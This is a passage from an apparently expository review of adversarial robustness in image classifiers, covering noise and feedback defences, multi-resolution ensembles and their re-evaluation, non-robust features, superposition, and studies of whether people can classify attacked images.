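Borji suggested that feedback connections are the most important component missing from current networks. A team in Tübingen led by Markus Siegel, with Antonino Greco as first author, tested this idea by comparing image classifiers with and without feedback from later stages to earlier ones, according to idw's *Brain research* (2026), an October press release. The team also switched off units at random during training to imitate the random variation of nerve cells.

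Feedback alone helped little, though Greco said the team had expected it to be enough. Networks with both feedback and random switching became substantially more robust to noise and targeted attacks, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of images. The release gives no accuracies, so the result cannot be compared with the benchmark records. The random switching is just dropout, which had already helped an adversarially trained network without feedback in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

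In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern of the noise affects robustness. They attacked the inputs of a small convolutional network and recorded how the values inside one of its layers changed. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer, so the noise was strongest in the directions that attacks affect most. Finally, they retrained the later layers on clean images with this noise present, which should teach those layers to ignore these directions.

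On Fashion-MNIST, under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range, adding noise with the full pattern to the second layer gave 54% accuracy. Equally strong noise gave 37% if it kept only each value's own variability and 26% if it treated all values alike. The full pattern had no such advantage in the first layer, where it gave 49%, compared with 56% for noise that kept only each value's own variability and 50% for noise that treated all values alike.

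A pattern derived from images with ordinary random noise worked about as well as one derived from attacked images, and at the larger budget of 0.18 it did better (33% against 25%). As in randomised smoothing, stronger noise increased resistance to gradient-based attacks but significantly reduced clean accuracy.

These robust accuracies may be too high. They were measured with AutoPGD, which in its standard form does not average over noise in the gradients, and this network's gradients change randomly from run to run. The full pattern also helped much less under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This would be expected if part of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

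### Many resolutions at once

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based their classifier on the fact that people never see an object as one fixed image, because their eyes make constant small movements and their vision is sharp only near the centre. The classifier therefore receives each 32-by-32 image together with copies reduced to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, each with its own random noise, small shift, and change of contrast and colour. It classifies the whole stack at once.

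The design also uses predictions from several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers often still detect a dog. In a simple average, a large error in one layer could outweigh the other layers' scores, so they invented a rule named CrossMax to combine them.

Suppose a fooled layer scores "dog" 20 points above "cat", while two others favour "cat" by 3 and 2 points. The average favours "dog" by 5. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves "cat" with −20, 0 and 0 and "dog" with 0, −3 and −2. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which is zero for both here, and takes the middle value. "Cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets −2, so the two sound layers win. (For layers of a single network, the rule takes a value of a chosen rank, such as the third highest, instead of the middle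 one.)

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their networks, without any adversarial training, reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, both of which would have been records.

Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the version without adversarial training and cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 11%. The table shows the accuracy after each improvement to their attack.

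| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + attack a version that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + average over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, probably because its many steps helped it work despite the noise. Bypassing CrossMax caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and the chosen layer can change abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients guide attacks poorly.

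A simple check would have revealed the weakness of the original tests. Zhang and colleagues retrained the final layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found an adversarial example for only 60% of the images.

The design still does better than an ordinary network, which scores close to zero, but the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues is about four times as robust on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained versions may do better, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release them, so Zhang and colleagues could not check the 78% and 51% figures.

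Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trusted their network because the changes that made it misclassify an image often looked like the wrong class to people, as they tend to for adversarially trained networks. They proposed that any network is robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues' results contradict this, since some of their successful attacks also added recognisable features of the wrong class, including one that made a cat look like a dog.

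## Experiments on the features networks learn

An ordinary image classifier may fail under attack because it relies on patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this idea by changing the training images but not the training method.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust if the attacker can push it below zero. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness,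 so it does not favor ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

### Training on images without non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to isolate the ones a robust network uses. For each CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, they picked another training image at random. They adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the values in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those for the dog, then labelled the result "dog". The features that the robust network uses now indicate a dog. The rest of the picture comes from the randomly chosen image, so it should not help to predict "dog".

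They then trained new networks on the filtered images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The table shows accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with two budgets.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.25 (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
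| Filtered by a robust network | ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Filtered by an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robustly filtered images gave a network some robustness, although the training set contained no attacked images. The control in the last row shows that rebuilding the images produces robustness only if the filter is itself robust.

At the larger budget, training on the filtered images gave less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Building the images from random noise instead of other photographs raised robust accuracy to 29.40%. At a budget of 0.25, the network trained on these noise-based images scored 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Roughly half of the drop between training images and ordinary test images therefore came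 from imperfect generalisation, and the other half from the difference between rebuilt images and photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained networks with other architectures on the rebuilt images, which suggests that the images didn't just encode the robust network's weights. The results show that the choice of features can make a network robust, but the method still needs an adversarially trained network to find the robust features.

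### Training on images with seemingly wrong labels

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the images look almost unchanged, so the new labels appear wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

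| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on unaltered images | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random class, on attacked images | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class in the list, on attacked images | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The result in the last row is the most surprising. Every dog in that training set is labeled "frog", because frogs come after dogs in the list of classes. The network trained on it still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. If it had learned from visible shapes, it would have called real dogs frogs and got almost everything wrong, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

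When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the result reversed. The new network classified 5.8% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%, so it had learned the visible shapes. An attack on a robust network evidently does not add strong non-robust features.

Gabriel Goh objected that the attack might also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. With random labels, the original shapes do not predict the label, so even a small leak of robust features could help. Goh found that a network could get a little test accuracy from this leak. The control by Ilyas and colleagues also supports the objection, since random labels with alterations from a robust network gave 25.2% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The experiment with shifted labels largely answers the objection because the original shapes then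 consistently indicate the wrong class, which should outweigh any leak.

Goh also pointed out that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose. A feature could combine a robust signal, such as furriness, with a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The fur would make the feature useful, and an attacker could reverse the feature by changing the fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that a network could not have learned to classify real photographs from alterations to a useless pattern.

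Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn a good classifier. These attacks look like faults in one network. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such attacks exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable. They add that the example fits their account of transfer, in which an attack fools several networks because they have learned the same non-robust features. In their test of five architectures, those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

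*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels. The accuracies above show that these features are useful to supervised classifiers, which are the networks adversarial training is meant to protect.

### How this explains the loss of clean accuracy

Giving up useful features should lower clean accuracy, and Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect exactly for two classes that form Gaussian clouds, a setting loosely based on the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training under ℓ2 learns the correct means but overstates the variances. When the features are independent, a feature with variance σ² gets the learned variance

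½σ² + c + √(cσ² + ¼σ⁴)

where c grows with the perturbation budget. Suppose a strong feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a faint one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both have a mean of one standard deviation, so they are equally informative. With c set to 0.1 for illustration, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.137, and the two classifiers compare as follows.

| Training | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on the faint feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.2 (%) |
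|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 | 92 | 50 |
| Adversarial | 0.84 | 0.73 | 86 | 79 |

Adversarial training reduces the weight on the faint feature by more than 90%, which lowers clean accuracy by six points because that feature was as informative as the strong one.

This explains the loss of clean accuracy better than it explains the within-model gap. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the filtering experiment lost only 4.4 points of clean accuracy, but its gap was about 20 points. Ilyas and colleagues suggest a link to the shortage of data. Discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each training image, so a network should need more images to learn the remaining features well. That fits the poor generalisation of adversarially trained networks, although the experiments on mislabelled images do not test it.

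### Which features gradient descent selects

Ordinary training can make a classifier rely on fragile features even when it could be just as accurate without them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a version of their Gaussian problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss leads to a different classifier that is accurate but fragile, and only adversarial training produces the robust one.

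*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves something similar for two-layer networks with ReLU activations. It analyses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and shows that it favours non-robust solutions even when robust ones exist. The result holds even for attacks on the training images, where robustness should be easiest to achieve. In these cases the combination of network and training method causes the lack of robustness, and a different architecture could in principle correct it.

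Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied data in which each class consists of several well-separated clusters. On such data, a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow classifies new examples correctly but fails under small attacks, although a much more robust network of the same kind exists. They replaced ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU", which raises the activation to a power. Neurons then tend to align with the centres of individual clusters, and the trained network withstands attacks of a fixed size.

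An example shows why raising the response to a power can help. Suppose that cats and dogs each come in 50 varieties, and that the network has one neuron for each variety, with all the neurons' directions perpendicular to each other. A cat picture produces a response of 1 in the neuron for its variety. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can add about 0.028 of each of the 50 dog directions. With ReLU, the dog neurons' responses add up to 1.41, which exceeds the cat neuron's response, so the network answers "dog". If the activation cubes each response, the dog responses add up to only 0.001, and the answer remains "cat".

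Min and Vidal also found that shallow networks with their activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. It is uncertain whether this carries over to the deep networks on the leaderboard. For comparison, Peng and colleagues gained only about 3.5 points by switching from ReLU to SiLU.

### Superposition and interference

In the cat and dog example, every variety had its own direction. A network with more features than dimensions cannot give each feature its own direction, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works on natural images because most features are absent from any one image, so few interfere at the same time.

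Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be how strongly the image activates it. The layer holds the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. If a later layer reads feature j by projecting this sum onto vⱼ, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over every other feature i. The added term is the interference, and it would be zero if the directions were perpendicular. On a natural image, the few active features contribute small amounts that partly cancel, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove what is left.

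An attacker can make small contributions from many features add up in a target feature's reading. When 100 directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. Suppose the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.01, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering the rest. The target's reading rises by about 99 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2. The combined change has a length of about 0.1, so it moves the reading twice as far as a change of the same length to the target feature alone.

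Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct all 100. They took this design from a 2022 report by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Because the features are known, they could measure the amount of superposition from the weights. They controlled that amount by varying the sparsity of the features, since a network stores more features when each one is rarely active. They measured vulnerability by how much the reconstruction error grew under an ℓ2 attack one tenth as long as the average input.

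Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, although it dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same sparsity, and were less vulnerable. In the example examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. In these toy networks, therefore, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and training for robustness reduced superposition. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the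 features probably matters as well as their number.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this result to non-robust features using the same kind of network. In one experiment, 30 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept every feature at the two highest sparsity levels.

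The design of the data made this outcome likely. At the highest sparsity level, the attack's budget is roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the network loses little by ignoring it. The experiment clearly illustrates how the two accounts could fit together, but it provides little evidence of how often features in photographs divide so neatly.

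### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of learned directions. The reconstruction error should be larger when a layer represents more features. On ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the error was smaller for the more robust networks at the same sparsity.

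The smaller errors could have another cause, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. If adversarial training makes a layer's values vary in fewer directions, those values become easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

They also counted the active autoencoder features in ResNet18. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the one-step FGSM attack left it almost unchanged at 128. They would expect the rise under PGD if an attack works by activating many interfering features, but a strong attack could also activate many features as a side effect of pushing the image far from natural ones.

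Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) get a different result by counting features another way in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks, where the true amount is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

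By this measure, adversarial training increased the number of features while making the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, the number fell. Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

Both measures depend on how well an autoencoder recovers the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

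### Predicting attacks from overlapping features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where the weights give each class's direction. Their simplest network compresses its input with a matrix W and then scores each class by projecting the result onto that class's direction. The ℓ2 attack that most increases the score of class k over class j is proportional to

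Wᵀ(vₖ − vⱼ)

The attack therefore depends on how the directions are arranged. Suppose class 1 points along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1), and class 3 halfway between them. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 does not change the inputs for class 3, because class 3's direction is perpendicular to the difference between the other two. If class 3 points along (1, −1) instead, the same attack strongly suppresses its inputs, although class 3 is neither the starting class nor the target.

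The attacks PGD found almost exactly matched the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network lies close to the predicted direction whether or not features overlap.

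The experiments that changed the overlap are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With 2 dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. (More classes also make the task harder, but in a 5-dimensional layer the same increase in classes per dimension lowered robust accuracy from 92.0% to 33.5%.)

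They also tested why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged seven classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of inputs tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. In this setting, similar geometry explains transfer very well. It may also explain what Ilyas and colleagues observed, since similar training data could lead different networks to arrange their features in similar ways.

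Stevinson and colleagues ran a more realistic test on vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores, trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They measured how strongly the overlap between class directions correlated with the pattern of an attack's effects on classes other than its source and target. The table gives this correlation and the robust accuracy under PGD, both at a budget of 2/255.

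| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

Overlap in the narrow layer predicted what the attacks did, but removing most of it hardly made the network more robust. Even with a dimension for every class, a weak attack made the network misclassify about 85% of the images it had classified correctly. Stevinson and colleagues point out that robust accuracy stayed flat while clean accuracy rose, so the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. These results also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer was not the main cause of the errors. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control.

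### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a trade-off between robustness and capacity is unavoidable. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, and becoming robust would mean giving up that advantage. Stevinson and colleagues conclude more narrowly that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and in many networks that may be something other than superposition.

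The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, particularly the finding that transformers stayed vulnerable with ten dimensions for ten classes. Even if the stronger claim is right, it applies to a network of fixed size. A wider network could store the same features with less overlap, though Stevinson and colleagues note that larger networks also tend to learn more features.

Testing the stronger claim would require changing superposition in a real network and measuring robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this. Stevinson and colleagues later made a partial attempt, using a narrow layer in an image classifier to control overlap between features, but this also changed the layer's width. A cleaner experiment would reduce the overlap between a fixed set of features without changing the network's capacity.

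Elhage and colleagues (2022) predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some of their neurons on each input. Extra neurons add little computation in these networks, so fewer features should have to share a neuron. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction. They also describe work by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several sparser ones without adding non-zero weights. This reduced the mixing of features within neurons and improved accuracy, and random splits worked almost as well. Adversarially training a split network and an unsplit one would be a useful test of whether less sharing narrows the gap between robust and clean accuracy.

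### Attempts to control features

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on features, a preference built in before the network sees any data. In their Gaussian model, a larger perturbation budget makes the classifier rely more on the attacker's measure of distance and less on which features predict the label. They conclude that making a network both robust and understandable to people will require explicitly including human preferences in its training.

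An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget is a crude way to express a preference for features that people would use. It penalises every feature that a small change can reverse, including any that people would use, and it permits patterns that make no sense to people if those patterns are large enough. More direct methods change the features inside the network.

MeanSparse is an add-on applied to a network after adversarial training. It records the average and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training images, then replaces any value within a chosen distance of the average with the average itself. The idea is that small deviations carry little information about the image but give an attacker many places to hide a change.

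Suppose a channel's average is 1 and the chosen distance is 0.2, so the add-on replaces values between 0.8 and 1.2 with 1. Moving a value from 0.9 to 1.1 then has no effect, because the output stays at 1. But moving a value from 1.15 to 1.25 changes the output from 1 to 1.25, a change of 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would be without the add-on. An attack can therefore exploit values near the threshold if it can find them. Under an adaptive attack, the add-on's apparent improvement over the CIFAR-10 record disappeared.

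Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, rescale features instead of erasing them. Their module, A3, usually sits after the last block of the network. A small learned layer selects some of the channels, and the module adds up the absolute values in all channels (s₁) and in the selected ones (s₂). It then calculates

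f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 200, for instance, f is 0.77, so the selected channels shrink to 23% of their size and the others to 77%.

During training, the module also produces an amplified version by adding the same fractions instead of subtracting them. One extra loss term applies when the network does worse on an attacked image with attenuated features than on the clean image with amplified ones. Another pulls the attenuated outputs for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified output. At test time, the network uses only the attenuated features.

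The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including a test in which Gonçalves and colleagues switched off the module after training.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

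Robust accuracy rises 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module on accounts for 7.1 of the points gained under PGD and 0.6 of those gained under AutoAttack. The rescaling seems mostly to make PGD less effective, while the extra training losses provide most of the added robustness. Across two networks and three training methods on CIFAR-10, the gains under AutoAttack ranged from 1.4 to 3.4 points.

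The baseline also makes the improvement look larger. The plainly trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues reached 46.74% under AutoAttack, half a point below the network with A3, though its clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. The same difference between attacks is larger for two older modules in the comparison, which suppress channels that seem non-robust. They raised accuracy under PGD by one to two points but lowered it under AutoAttack by slightly less than one.

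Gonçalves and colleagues checked for the usual signs of gradient masking and found none, but they did not design an attack for the module itself. A simple adaptive attack would create the altered images with the module off and then test them with it on. A similar transfer attack exposed a weakness in the 2021 design based on differential equations.

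## Tests of whether people can classify the attacked images

A perfect score on a robustness benchmark is a sensible target only if people would still give every attacked image its original label. If people see a dog in an attacked photograph of a horse, a network that labels it "dog" is marked wrong for giving the same label they would, and that error is not a fault in the network. Testing people on the attacked images helps to estimate how many of a network's errors are of this kind.

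### The study behind the 90% figure

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their record CIFAR-10 network and kept the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that it got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

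On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 was right on 44%. The people did not label the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right, which gives a human accuracy of

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

Most of this figure comes from the assumption. The result would have been at least 73.7% whatever the three people had answered, and scoring ten points better on the difficult images would have raised it by only 2.6 points. The assumption is also generous, because people make mistakes even on clean images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected a distribution of human labels for every unaltered CIFAR-10 test image to capture people's uncertainty about them. If people misjudged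 2% of the 7,371 images, the estimate would fall to about 89%.

The attack appears to account for only six or seven of the 9.5 points missing from human accuracy. The three people scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the difficult images, but still got roughly 300 of them wrong. The estimate may be slightly too high, because they had already seen the attacked version of each image when they labelled the clean one.

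### How a small change can hide the original class

Many edges in a photograph are faint enough that changing each pixel by 8 brightness steps, out of a range of 255, can reverse them. Suppose a horse's neck is 12 steps darker than the field behind it. An attacker can lighten the neck by 8 steps and darken the field by 8, which leaves the neck 4 steps lighter. The same method can erase an outline or draw a new one nearby. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a head may cover only a few pixels, so a handful of such edits can make it look like another animal's.

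An attack on an ordinary network can reverse non-robust features, so it usually doesn't need to alter the shapes that people use to classify images. Adversarially trained networks rely less on non-robust features, so attacks on them more often have to alter those shapes and should produce more images that mislead people.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object. The table compares the network's score with the estimated human score, before and after removing the invalid images.

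| Images counted | Number | Record network (%) | Estimated human accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 73.71 | 90.46 | 16.75 |
| Valid only | 9,273 | 79.49 | 96.46 | 16.97 |

### What a ceiling of 90% changes

Measured against a ceiling of 90% rather than 100%, a network with 75% robust accuracy is 15 points short instead of 25. This is a large correction, but most of the shortfall remains. Invalid images account for only 28% of the record network's errors under attack, and people correctly classify most of the attacked images it gets wrong.

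If the record network classified attacked images as accurately as people do, its robust accuracy would still be three or four points below its clean accuracy of 93.68%.

A network could still score above 90%. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are far enough apart that some classifier could give every attacked image its original label, even where people now see something different. Those answers would count as correct on the benchmark, although the classifier would be ignoring visible changes. The limit for networks therefore need not match the limit for people, so the predicted scaling plateau near 90% is only weak confirmation of the human figure.

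In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this problem in networks trained on MNIST digits. They altered digits to resemble another class and showed them to 40 people. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, an automated method changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and editing by hand changed it for 88%.

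One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, the match fell to 12%. The certificate's proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where the changes had turned the image into a different digit.

A network can also keep classifying an image correctly after people can no longer recognise the object. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images without changing the network's correct answers. The network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the accuracy of a separate recogniser, used as a substitute for people, fell to about 49%. A pilot study with five people supported the result.

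### Other experiments in which small changes misled people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern. The viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the attack to fool ten ordinary networks at once, each behind a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps, four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

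People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than on images where the same alteration was turned upside down before being added, so the loss of image quality alone did not explain the errors. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the class the attack aimed for more often than chance.

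With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original class. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and lateral connections in the visual system, which need time to act, may make people more robust. That would support Borji's call for networks with feedback. But Elsayed and colleagues also note that people may be vulnerable to other attacks, and that attacks made for networks without feedback may not transfer to people.

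In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people viewed two altered versions of one photograph with no time limit and chose which looked more like, say, a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, a small but reliable bias. A network that the attack had not been designed for chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people labelled a single image instead, they made few errors even at 16 steps, so a detectable influence on perception does not by itself make an image invalid.

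Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people much more than attacks on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. When a robust network guided the changes, at an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the robust network guided the changes towards a chosen animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

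An ℓ2 budget of 30 is large by benchmark standards. Each image contains 150,528 numbers, so this budget allows a typical change of about 20 steps per number. The ImageNet benchmark limits each change to 4 steps, which caps the ℓ2 length at about 6. The experiment therefore does not show that benchmark attacks on ImageNet produce many invalid images, though it does support the idea that attacks on robust networks alter features people use. Misleading people also took changes about twice as large as those that misled a comparable robust network equally often.

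The answers offered in a test can make people and networks seem to agree more than they do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to a wide range of adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak, and that it fell close to chance with controls for the choice of images and answers. People could often make an educated guess from a superficial feature such as colour.

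This is also a reason to be cautious about a demonstration in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). When a lecture audience saw images attacked within 8/255, most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network did. But the demonstration used only two images, and the audience chose from a short list.

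### How far the CIFAR-10 estimate can be trusted

Three people are too few to show how much human performance varies, and these three were on the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably helped them, but they had no extensive training in the task. A larger study with outside participants could change the estimate by a few points. It should also mix in some of the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, to test the assumption that people classify all of them correctly.

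People are probably easier to mislead with tiny images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled larger photographs covered by geometric patterns, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. That attack works differently, so the result does not give a ceiling for ImageNet, but it is a reason not to apply the 90% figure from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

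The most important limitation is that AutoAttack searched for images that one network would misclassify. Some of these also misled people, but an attack designed to mislead people might find invalid versions of many more photographs, including some of the 7,371, which would bring the human score below 90%. Attacks on a less robust network would probably mislead people less often and give a higher score. The 90% figure is best read as combining human accuracy on the images this network misclassified with an assumption about the rest.

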